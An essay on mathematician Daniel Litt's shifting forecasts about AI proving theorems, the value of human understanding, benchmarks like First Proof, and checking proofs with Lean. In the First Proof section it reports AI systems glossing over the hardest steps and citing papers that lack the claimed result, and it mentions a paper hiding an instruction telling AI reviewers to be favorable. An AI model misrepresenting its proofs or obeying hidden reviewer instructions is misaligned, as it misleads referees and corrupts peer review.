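# Daniel Litt's views on AI, proof and the future of mathematicians

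## Who Daniel Litt is and how his expectations of AI changed

Daniel Litt is an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. He works in number theory and algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations describe, and comments publicly on what AI systems can and cannot do in mathematics. *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes him as a long-time evaluator of AI models who is known for pushing back against hype. In February, August and September 2026, he published three essays on what happens to his profession when AI systems can prove theorems. His forecasts changed considerably over those months, and in August he conceded a bet he had made against AI.

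### Theorems, papers and proof checkers

A research mathematician's main product is the theorem, a precise statement with a proof. A proof is an argument that establishes the statement beyond doubt. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so any prime that divides it must be missing from the list. This proof relies on the fact that every whole number above one has a prime divisor. Mathematicians call a smaller result used to prove a theorem a lemma.

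A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved, and some turn out to be false. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fourth power. Noam Elkies found a counterexample in 1988 with a clever computer search. Litt mentioned this case in a podcast with the research group Epoch AI to point out that computers were changing mathematics well before language models.

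Mathematicians share theorems in papers, usually with an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose for human experts to check. The author posts the paper on arXiv, the public server where mathematicians put their work before refereeing, and submits it to a journal. Other experts then referee the paper, checking the argument and judging whether the result is interesting enough for that journal. This can take many months. Litt estimates that mathematicians typically write one or two papers a year, and he had so far published one in the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most selective journals in the field. Solving a hard problem is not enough to get a paper into the *Annals*. Litt and his collaborator Aaron Landesman once solved a problem that had been open for forty years, but they did not publish the solution there because, in hindsight, it wasn't that interesting.

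Formalization, a different kind of check, means rewriting definitions, statements and proofs in a language whose every logical step a computer can check. Mathematicians most often use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. An informal proof may skip a step as obvious, but Lean accepts a proof only after somebody supplies that step or calls on a procedure that does. Nobody doubted that this was possible in principle, since nearly all of mathematics follows from ZFC, a short list of standard axioms that Quanta Magazine describes as so widely accepted that mathematicians hardly think about them. The obstacle was the labor involved. Autoformalization, which is formalization by an AI system, removes much of that labor, and Litt always expected it to progress quickly. He told Epoch AI that he was not putting effort into Lean himself because he expected the automatic tools to improve dramatically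 within a few years.

### Early doubts and a bet

Litt began experimenting with language models in 2020. One of his early tests was a Dungeons and Dragons game, according to the mathematician Tai-Danae Bradley, who interviewed him for a podcast (*A Glimpse into the AI Era of Math with Daniel Litt*). By 2026 he was using models for literature search, coding and finding counterexamples.

Litt first judged a model favorably as a research aid on 1 February 2025, in a comment on o3-mini-high, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. The software developer Simon Willison copied the comment onto his blog (Willison (2025)). Litt began with how colleagues talk: one asks a question, the other offers an intuition that doesn't quite make sense, and they go back and forth until they reach something correct. A source can therefore be wrong and still be useful if one can question it. By that standard, he found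 the model "orders of magnitude less useful" than an expert colleague, though it knew about far more subjects than any colleague.

A month later he was mocking people who expected much more. On 9 March 2025 he wrote that AI would soon smell flowers for you, adding, "It'll be the flower too." The thread led to a wager with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Litt bet $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that by 2030 no AI system would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those published in the *Annals* in 2025. Under the terms Besiroglu (2025) recorded in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the system could use at most $100,000 of computing per paper and receive no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt would be the judge.

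Those odds put the chance of an AI success at about 25 percent. Litt thought success was possible, and he and Besiroglu differed mainly over how soon it would come. In an August 2026 interview, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt recalled that he had expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades, while Besiroglu expected it sooner. Litt also thought it quite likely that AI would have some part in an *Annals* paper by 2030, but he doubted that it would write one alone.

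In July 2025, internal models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Litt called an AI gold immensely impressive but explained why it did not mean that mathematics was "solved", in a thread that Willison (2025) also preserved. Contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as obstacles, but added that some or all of them might soon be overcome, or might already have been.

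Litt thought these obstacles were largely the same ones that kept AI out of many other jobs. That makes his 2025 skepticism easier to test than the common view that mathematics needs a spark no machine can have. He later told Epoch AI that models could not yet do any task that takes a person six months, but that once they could complete software projects on that scale, he would not be surprised to see them doing high-quality mathematics too.

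### The forecasts of January 2026

The Epoch podcast is the fullest record of what Litt expected before he changed his mind. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) dates the podcast to January 2026, but Litt's remarks about papers he had been counting in September and October suggest it was recorded somewhat earlier.

He put the hardest problems AI could then solve at about the level of an easy or middling Olympiad problem. He thought that in his own field, a model asked to prove a statement mostly looked for something close to it in the literature and added a step or two of reasoning. When he asked models for ideas on deep open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. He said he would be impressed if a model came up with an interesting new definition, made a conjecture about some new phenomenon, built a theory, or found a technique with no precursor in the literature, but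 he had not seen one do any of these.

Litt wavered on the bet. He said at one point that he had probably moved further toward his own side since making it, but a few minutes later he said that 25 percent felt "a little bit low", based only on "vibes". He had also come to think the bet was a poor measure of what he cared about, which was whether AI would outdo humans across mathematical research. He pointed out that some mathematicians produce *Annals* papers far more cheaply than he does, yet he can still prove some theorems that they probably couldn't in the same time. Similarly, a model might be very strong at certain kinds of mathematics and still leave plenty for others to do.

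Litt expected AI to solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems autonomously within ten years. These are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Litt put the chance that anyone would prove it in that time at about 15 percent. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved a generalized form of it, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on the news the day he heard it, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

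Litt asked how much low-hanging fruit mathematics contains, meaning important questions that stay open only because nobody has given them enough attention. If there were a lot, he argued, mathematicians should occasionally stumble on a very short proof of a well-known conjecture, and they rarely do. He took this as mild evidence that the famous open problems are open because they are hard. But this inference covers only what human mathematicians, each with a narrow specialty and limited time, are likely to stumble on. It applies much less to a searcher that has read the whole literature and can try a great many ideas with little effort. Events challenged his reasoning within months. By July 2026 an AI model had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an old and well-known claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, and in Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* he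 was discussing how much low-hanging fruit might still be unnoticed.

### From revision to concession

Litt publicly revised his expectations in February 2026, in the essay "Mathematics in the Library of Babel". In a passage that Marginal Revolution reproduced, he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet and had underestimated the pace of progress. He described this as the end of a slow revision over the previous year, and said that much of the essay did not differ factually from what he had written before. His expectation of the speed of progress had changed most. In the same month, a group of mathematicians began First Proof, which tests AI systems on lemmas from mathematicians' unpublished work.

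In April, Litt told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI was changing how mathematics is done even by solving easy problems. But in the July interview with Bain Capital Ventures, he still held that the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture, both Millennium problems, would require new ideas of a kind that models had shown no sign of producing.

Then, on 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the computing cost under $2,000 per problem, but that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Those failures matter for the wager's cost limit, though perhaps not by much. The $100,000 that Litt and Besiroglu allowed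 for one paper would pay for fifty attempts at $2,000 each, so even one success in fifty would have stayed within budget.

Litt conceded the bet within days, more than three years early. No AI-written paper had appeared in the *Annals*, so the terms had not strictly been met. Litt told Be Giant that the event he had bet against had not happened yet, but that he expected it very soon. His concession is therefore better evidence of what he expected in August 2026 than of what the models could do then.

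He acknowledged that he had been wrong about timing and about how the abilities fit together. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but this turned out to be "definitely not true". The models' good work covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do. In his view, they still lacked many human skills but could compensate with strengths far beyond those of humans, above all how much they knew. Some of the obstacles listed in the July 2025 thread may therefore never have needed removing, if a model could reach a good theorem another way.

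Litt wrote that AI models did not yet seem able to do some kinds of high-quality research, but that he expected this to be "a matter of (not too much) time." The economist Noah Smith quoted the remark in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* and concluded that Litt no longer saw any important type of mathematics as safe for long. That is a fair reading, though the remark includes neither a date nor a probability.

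### The status of the three essays

Apart from Litt's comments on the bet, the February essay is a thought experiment, and its argument does not depend on how soon capable AI arrives. Its title comes from Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible book, and Litt uses an imagined library to ask what would be left for mathematicians to do.

*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), the August essay, presents a scenario from a talk Litt had just given at a summit on the future of mathematics in OpenAI's offices. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had asked him to describe the future that everyone there would like to avoid. The participants assumed that AI will become robustly superhuman, meaning better than the best human mathematicians at most or all parts of mathematics. In Litt's story, which runs year by year from 2026, mathematical progress stalls anyway. Litt jokes that he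 certainly managed to neglect correctness, after Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, advised the speakers to put detail before it. He also states that the story is "not a prediction", so it would be a mistake to score its dates as forecasts.

Litt takes the danger seriously. In a Washington Post report on the summit, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said there was "a chance" of a world with no high-quality mathematical research and no human expertise left. In September he said the gloomy outcome was plausibly the default if academic mathematics does not adapt, but he thought mathematicians would avoid it. So far as he makes a forecast, it depends on what universities, journals and funders do.

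The September essay, *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), makes recommendations on the premise that robustly superhuman systems "will be here soon". Five weeks earlier, that had been a working assumption for a workshop, but now Litt expected it himself, based on a trend. Three years before the essay, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers; a year before it, they matched Olympiad gold medalists; now they were settling major open questions unaided. He found it hard to imagine this trend continuing for another year, but expected that it would.

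Litt himself had argued in January that a system can advance quickly in some parts of mathematics and lag in others for a long time, and that objection applies to this kind of extrapolation. Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, a podcast of 1 September, discussed the models' weakness at intuition, building theories and finding the right questions. A week later, Litt gave a talk at Harvard (Litt (2026), in *Working with LLMs to do high quality math*) about experiments in which the models assist a mathematician rather than work alone. In his September essay, he grants that AI arguably still trails humans at theory-building, asking questions and exposition. But he thinks it unwise to rebuild the profession around those gaps, because models improve faster than universities reform, and mathematicians can adjust later if a gap turns out to be permanent.

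Readers who reject Litt's forecast can still accept his recommendations. He writes that these require only the weaker premise that producing mathematical text is becoming separate from understanding mathematics. A mathematician could agree with that in September 2026 without any view on when, or whether, AI will become robustly superhuman.

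## What mathematics is for if machines can prove the theorems

Litt's case for human mathematicians is meant to hold even if machines become good at everything. In the February essay, he supposes that the proving is already finished and asks what a mathematician would do next. In September, he argued that theorems were never the goal.

### The library and the monkey

Litt imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem of ZFC. In Borges's story, the librarians despair because almost every book is gibberish and nobody can find the good ones. Litt removes that difficulty by adding guides who can find an answer and explain it. A visiting mathematician first asks about the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician then gets to work, even though every answer is on the shelves, because the aim was to understand mathematics and nobody can do that for someone else.

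The September essay reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If the goal of mathematics were to prove theorems, Litt writes, it would be trivial to automate. A computer or a monkey could repeatedly apply the rules of deduction to the axioms of ZFC without regard to meaning. A program that lists all strings of symbols in order of length and keeps the valid proofs will eventually prove any given theorem. Solving open problems is no better as a goal, since the monkey can also conjecture every mathematical proposition in alphabetical order. Nobody would call this mathematics, so Litt concludes that theorems only stand in for what mathematicians really want.

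The argument works only against a crude version of the view that mathematics is about theorems, in which mathematicians want all of them. Mathematicians want interesting theorems within their lifetimes, and the monkey would spend any realistic length of time on trivial ones.

Litt deals with this by making the monkey very smart. Now it understands its results, explains them beautifully, has a good sense of what humans find interesting, answers many of the most pressing open questions and asks deeper ones. He still thinks human mathematicians are needed, because the machine "would not, in itself, produce human understanding of those answers." Readers can accept that the first monkey shows a definition is wrong whatever they care about, but the smart monkey leaves humans a role only if human understanding is worth having. Litt states this condition himself, writing that "if we value human understanding",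 the need for mathematicians will be greater than ever.

### Two goals, and an older version of the argument

Litt admits that mathematicians do not agree on what they are trying to do. Some want to solve problems, some think of mathematics as play or poetry, and others believe they are exploring a realm that exists independently of them. His own answer is to produce and understand high-quality mathematics, and to produce high-quality mathematicians. He calls this answer self-referential, and leaves it to the mathematical community to decide, as it always has, what counts as high quality. He counts teaching the general public to think mathematically as part of the second goal.

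The second goal is harder to hand to a machine. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, illustrated this in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. He said that the first time a model answers an Olympiad question, it is exciting because the field has reached a milestone, but when a student first answers one, it is exciting because the student has learned how to think. A better model does not make the student's achievement redundant.

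William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work on the geometry of surfaces and three-dimensional spaces, made much the same argument in 1994 in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He was replying to two colleagues who worried about loose standards of proof. Thurston thought the discussion should start from how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. He thought the proof was controversial because it didn't help people understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about whether the theorem was true played little part.

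Thurston's definition of mathematics is circular too, and deliberately so: mathematics is what mathematicians study, and mathematicians are the humans who advance human understanding of it. The word "humans" did not matter much in 1994, when whoever proved a theorem nearly always understood it, but Litt's argument depends heavily on it.

Several mathematicians took up this idea in 2026. David Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with Thurston's later remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis adds that he never wrote down his own best theorem, except as an informal remark on the last slide of a talk shortly after he left academia. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Benjamin Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work and thinks the current anxiety is "attached to the wrong loss." On the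 Quanta podcast, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study compared doing mathematics to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar.

A skeptic might suspect that mathematicians are playing down theorems because machines are learning to prove them. Vakil insisted that mathematicians have always valued understanding, and Thurston's essay is good evidence for this because it came out three decades before anyone had such a motive. But the essay is evidence only of what mathematicians say they value, and Litt concedes that in practice they have pursued their goals mainly by proving theorems.

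Litt expects "an incredible, wonderful explosion of mathematics" to create more need for mathematicians, but Thurston's essay also describes an episode that suggests it could just as easily drive them away. In the 1970s Thurston proved results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other people left the field. Mathematicians advised one another to avoid the subject because he was cleaning it out. Thurston thought there was more to discover, but that his papers had given others his results without the ways of thinking behind them. One fast prover was enough to reduce the number of people who understood a subject, even with plenty left to understand. When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing how he thought, and that field grew, but an AI system might not make a similar correction.

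### What comparative advantage does and does not promise

Litt also draws on the distinction in economics between absolute and comparative advantage. Someone has an absolute advantage at a task if they do it with less effort than anyone else, and a comparative advantage if they give up less of something else to do it than others would. A robustly superhuman AI would have an absolute advantage at everything in mathematics but could not have a comparative advantage at everything.

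The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there are only two products, proofs and expositions, where an exposition explains a result clearly to other people.

| | Hours per proof | Hours per exposition | Proofs given up per exposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Human | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |

The AI is faster at both proofs and expositions. But in the time each takes to write one exposition, the AI could produce two proofs and the human only 1.2, so the human has the comparative advantage in exposition. If the human spends 12 hours writing one more exposition and the AI writes one fewer, the human produces 1.2 fewer proofs and the AI produces two more. The total number of expositions stays the same, and the number of proofs rises by 0.8.

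Having a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the human a living wage. Suppose an hour of the AI's time costs $1. Then an AI exposition costs $2, and a buyer who thinks the two versions equally good will pay the human no more than $2 for 12 hours' work, or about 17 cents an hour. If the cost of AI time falls to one cent an hour, the human's pay falls to less than a fifth of a cent an hour. The human still has the comparative advantage, because the last column of the table doesn't change.

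The extra proofs also matter only while AI time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy of the system for next to nothing, nobody needs a human to free up two hours of its time. Litt grants that AI attention will be far less scarce than human attention. In September he said that existing systems could already produce fairly high quality results at a marginal cost of a few dollars.

The argument from understanding does not have this weakness. An AI can supply expositions, but people have to understand the mathematics for themselves, however cheap the AI is. Litt's case is stronger when it rests only on this argument. But the argument shows only that someone has to do the learning, and most learners are not paid.

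### Who would pay for it?

People may have good reasons to do mathematics without anyone having a reason to pay them for it, and Litt does not claim otherwise. In posts in May 2026 he wrote that the future of mathematicians, like that of all knowledge workers, depends on the shape of society. He does not think mathematics is any easier to automate than other desk work. If he is right, a society that no longer pays mathematicians will probably also have stopped employing most of its lawyers, analysts and programmers, and it will have much larger questions to settle than the future of mathematics departments.

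A serious objection to that view is that mathematics is almost entirely deductive and a computer can check its results. In Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Post-Postdoc ranks fields from deductive to inductive and expects AI to take over the deductive ones first. Physics is safer on this view because an experiment has to decide between rival theories. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, similarly said he expected the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

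That would put software in the same position as mathematics, a comparison Litt has drawn. But much desk work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can check whether a merger was wise, for example. So it is quite possible that mathematicians will face the problem some years before most other professions, and before there is any general arrangement to protect them.

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT make the most detailed case for continued jobs. They give seven grounds for thinking that mathematicians are relatively well placed, but warn that nobody can make a meaningful long-term prediction. They argue, for example, that someone will still have to formulate questions and decide which matter, interpret mathematical culture for others, and apply mathematics to new areas such as AI safety. They also expect students to keep wanting human teachers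 because people are social, and point out that society has long supported pure mathematics for the knowledge itself.

Etingof and Gerovitch's remaining reasons have more to do with how slowly institutions change. Donors have endowed a "noticeable share" of positions specifically for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. Educational systems also have a lot of inertia. These are good reasons to expect jobs in ten years, though they would apply equally well to a subject that had stopped being useful. Etingof and Gerovitch also point out that people with mathematics doctorates have always found good work outside academia because of their analytical skills. If Litt is right about desk work, this is their least convincing reason, because mathematicians would be competing with the same AI systems for those jobs.

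History is more reassuring about the survival of mathematics than about its survival as a profession. In *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that states began paying for pure research only in the seventeenth century. Before that, al-Khwarizmi had the support of the Abbasid caliphs, and Archimedes advised a king and designed military machines. Fermat worked in the law and did mathematics in his spare time. The subject has survived several changes in who paid for it, but a world with many amateurs like Fermat and no professors would still satisfy Litt's library argument.

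Funders may also not wait for the facts. Vakil told the Quanta audience that he worried less about AI itself than about people using it as a pretext for anti-intellectualism. He could imagine huge cuts to graduate programs within five years, and said cuts were already happening for reasons that did not make sense.

### If the machine understands it too

Litt's smart monkey understands the theorems it proves, so someone might ask why its understanding doesn't count. If what matters is that the truth is known and appreciated, perhaps it makes no difference whether a person or a model appreciates it.

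Litt has no argument against this beyond the value he places on human understanding, and it is hard to see what other argument he could give. Asking for one is a bit like asking why anyone should want to hear music that a device has already recorded perfectly. Etingof and Gerovitch likewise take it for granted that the knowledge to be expanded is human. Barak argues more practically that people need an educated society if they want to keep control of their own destiny, and all the more so as AI systems become more powerful. He adds that practical uses of pure research can take decades to appear, so nobody could soon verify that an all-machine community of researchers was as good as a human one. Barak's reasoning might persuade someone who has no feeling for mathematics, but it supports broad education and some expert oversight, and doesn't obviously require thousands of people working in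 algebraic geometry.

Venkatesh saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting, but he expected that using machines would rapidly change what mathematicians find interesting. If so, it makes little sense to list today's values and ask whether machines can satisfy them. Litt partly allows for this by leaving the definition of high-quality mathematics to the community, but he assumes that the community will go on caring about understanding.

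The other worry is that machines will become better than people at explaining and at asking questions, the two jobs that mathematicians most often reserve for themselves. In an interview, Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, discussed the difference between a proof and an explanation, and AI's potential to produce both. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually be better at choosing questions. Litt's argument still holds, because the guides in his library already explain everything and the visitor still has to understand it, which better guides make easier. Barak thinks people will keep up because abstraction has always let them compress knowledge. For example, universities now routinely teach quantum mechanics to undergraduates. He expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way, though people may not follow every step of a proof.

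If a mathematician's questions, proofs and explanations all come from a machine, the job becomes closer to that of a lifelong student than a researcher. Litt seems happy with much of that. The things he wants to keep include learning seminars, chance conversations, and "thousands of people that, together, slowly start to resolve their confusion." Others will feel that much of the appeal was in finding things out first, and nothing in the library can replace that.

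### The first question in the library

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which answered the library visitor's first question. The hypothesis amounts to a very tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it only as Lean code. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof checkers by the following day. In July 2025, in the thread that Willison preserved, Litt had said that such a proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. A week before the announcement, according to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

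The proof first raises the question of what is left for humans to contribute. In his May posts, Litt had described AI as working across many problems while humans go deep into one. Alpöge's account of the proof, which Mowshowitz reprinted, fits this description only at the start. Alpöge guided the work toward an analogy with an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had worked on a related problem in a setting where the tools are easier to use. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He wrote that one of Claude's suggestions was enough to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

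The proof also goes against what Litt told Bain Capital Ventures in July about the need for new ideas. Either the problem didn't need them or a model has now produced one. Alpöge's description suggests that a model did, though he works for the company that makes Claude. Depth no longer looks like a safe specialty for humans. This weakens any defense of mathematicians that relies on there being things machines can't do, but it doesn't affect the argument from understanding.

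The code came without the library's guides. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding his own proof, and said he intended to understand it and write it up properly. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that wants research to be free of AI companies, objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued the same day, that no human could reasonably claim to understand the document. The group argued that the hypothesis was valuable because it had guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the proof failed to advance understanding in the same way.

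Much of the value of the Riemann hypothesis came from what others built while failing to prove it. Riemann gave up on a proof after a few attempts because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose, according to a quotation that opens Aaronson's post. Vakil and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Quanta audience a similar story about Fermat's Last Theorem. Kontorovich said the theorem had no consequences in itself, but work on it had revealed that factorization into primes can fail to be unique in larger number systems, and had eventually led to the modern theory behind the proof. Defector concludes that good conjectures are a limited resource, which mathematicians replenish by struggling with the old ones. If machines settle questions faster than people can struggle with them, the supply may run out. Litt's smart monkey would ask new questions itself, so mathematics need not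 run out of them, but it is less clear whether humans would still develop the taste to appreciate them.

The association and Litt want much the same thing from mathematics but disagree about what to do. The association urges mathematicians to build a future that doesn't depend on AI models, whereas Litt wants a plan that does not require the technology to disappear.

Mathematicians' next steps were closer to Litt's story. In the first twelve days they cut the code from more than 17 million lines to about 300,000, and then compressed it as far as they could, to 76,000. Shorter code is not necessarily clearer, but Defector reported that by 2 December some Fields medalists were starting to understand the argument. People were also trying to formalize a separate, unfinished attempt by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without Claude, even though the hypothesis had already been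 settled. Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that this might be mathematics' "Move 37", after a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played when it beat a champion Go player in 2016. Litt's three essays predate the proof, so they contain a prediction of this behavior but no comment on it.

The most famous problem in mathematics was always going to attract readers, and two weeks is a short time, so a less famous problem offers better support for Litt. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. About a week later, Kontorovich said, human mathematicians used techniques from that solution to settle the sum-product problem, a question about whole-number arithmetic that had seemed completely unrelated. They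 had understood the model's solution well enough to find a use for it that nobody had asked the model for.

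## Checking machine-made proofs: refereeing and Lean

Other mathematicians could build on the unit distance solution because they knew it was right. In his February essay, Litt worried that this kind of knowledge was becoming harder to get. Models were producing correct work, but also wrong work whose errors took experts a lot of work to find. He argued that refereeing relies on authors who are trying to find the truth. When a human author writes that a step follows by a standard argument, the author has usually at least thought the argument through, and the referee can concentrate on steps that look doubtful. A model may write the same phrase without having any argument for the step.

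Refereeing is hard even when authors are honest. Greiffenhagen, who conducted 95 interviews with journal editors to study how mathematicians check correctness, quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that finding a mistake in an informal proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof.

### First Proof

Litt's main evidence was *First Proof* (February 2026), in which Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own research. Most were lemmas from larger works. They had solved each question in roughly five pages or less but had posted the solutions only in encrypted form, so that a model could not look them up. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the answers came out.

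Litt had expected AI systems to solve two or three of the problems, but he counted six to eight solved across all attempts. People had also announced wrong solutions as likely correct, and one wrong solution had reportedly passed an automated formal check. He found one credible Lean proof, for Problem 9, a question about algebraic relations among arrays of determinants. Abouzaid and colleagues had set no formal grading scheme, so the community had to settle informally which of the other solutions were right.

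For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran the tests themselves and recruited thirty referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that at least one of four AI systems solved seven of the ten problems, allowing for minor revisions. One solution took a new approach that impressed the referees. The wrong solutions support Litt's worry about refereeing. Careful detail normally reassures referees, but they repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

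First Proof (2026) published the results of its third and latest batch on 14 October. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several companies' models, solved nine, two more than in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the OpenAI model tested in June. These gains are only a rough measure of progress because the organizers had changed both the problems and the scoring, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against pooling the two batches.

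The new scoring addressed Litt's complaint directly. A wrong answer could now lose points, while a blank one scored zero, so a system had a reason to leave a problem blank when its answer was likely to be wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of all five systems. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five problems blank, which saved the referees some reading, and solved three of the five it attempted. Its failure rate on those five was still higher than GPT-6 Astra's, though five answers are too few to conclude much. The system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, and every answer it submitted contained major errors.

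GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to produce. Thirty experts met for two days to grade all the systems' answers, which numbered at most 45. The next batch is due in January 2027.

### Filtering a flood of papers

Suppose, as an illustration, that a journal's checker catches 90 percent of wrong papers and mistakenly rejects 10 percent of right ones. Its usefulness depends heavily on what people submit. Here is what happens to 100 submissions:

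| | 50 right, 50 wrong | 10 right, 90 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right papers that pass | 45 | 9 |
| Wrong papers that pass | 5 | 9 |
| Share of passing papers that are wrong | 10% | 50% |

The checker is equally good in both cases, but in the second case an accepted paper is as likely to be wrong as right. A filter that used to work well can therefore fail when wrong papers become easy to generate.

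Litt discusses using AI reviewers as one remedy. If only ten of 100 submissions are right, the checker would have to stop 89 of the 90 wrong ones, or about 99 percent, to get back to one wrong paper in ten. Checking everything twice would achieve this if the two checks failed independently, since about eight correct papers and one wrong paper would pass both rounds. But two runs of the same model are likely to miss some of the same errors.

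AI checkers may not yet be reliable enough to referee papers. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a language model break proofs into small self-contained pieces and check each separately. On 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems, both this method and a simpler one found around 90 percent of the errors. Rejecting a proof whenever any of several runs reported an error caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Research papers are longer and harder than competition proofs, so checkers may well find a smaller share of the errors in journal submissions. Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper that hid an instruction to AI reviewers to be favorable, in tiny text matching the color of a graph.

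Another remedy is to require a deposit, say $100, which the author loses if the checker rejects the paper. An author would then lose $10 on average by submitting a correct paper and $90 by submitting a wrong one. That would discourage people from submitting in bulk without checking, as long as they care about the money. An AI company probably wouldn't, while a graduate student might hesitate to submit even a correct paper.

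Accepting papers only from trusted authors would be the fastest way to improve the mix of submissions, if those authors still check what they submit. Litt objects that gatekeeping goes against the open spirit of mathematics, in which an argument should count no matter who makes it. In practice, the policy would also shut out unknown authors with correct proofs, and a better checker wouldn't help them because their papers would never reach it.

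Formalization offers a way to keep refereeing open to anyone, because nobody needs to know or trust the author of a proof that a computer can check. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom used this in a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, where a solution counts only if it is a Lean proof. Their paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, or about two problems, and four other models solved none. Referees would not have had to check the wrong attempts, however many there were.

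### What Lean certifies

Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks each proof step by step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, explain that users need to trust only this kernel. The proof can come from anywhere, including a model that guesses. The kernel could have a bug, and at least one has turned up, which is a good reason to run important proofs through several independent checkers.

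The larger gap is between the formal statement and the English one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that for any exponent *n* of three or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. A two-line version in Lean can use the standard type of natural numbers, which includes zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any supposed proof, so somebody trying to prove it would discover the mistake.

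A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If someone defines a class of surfaces so strictly that no surface belongs to it, then every claim about all surfaces in the class is true, and Lean will accept a valid but worthless proof of it. A reader must also check that the code adds no axioms, since Lean lets users declare new ones.

Finding such mistakes can require reading many definitions. According to Xena, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions.

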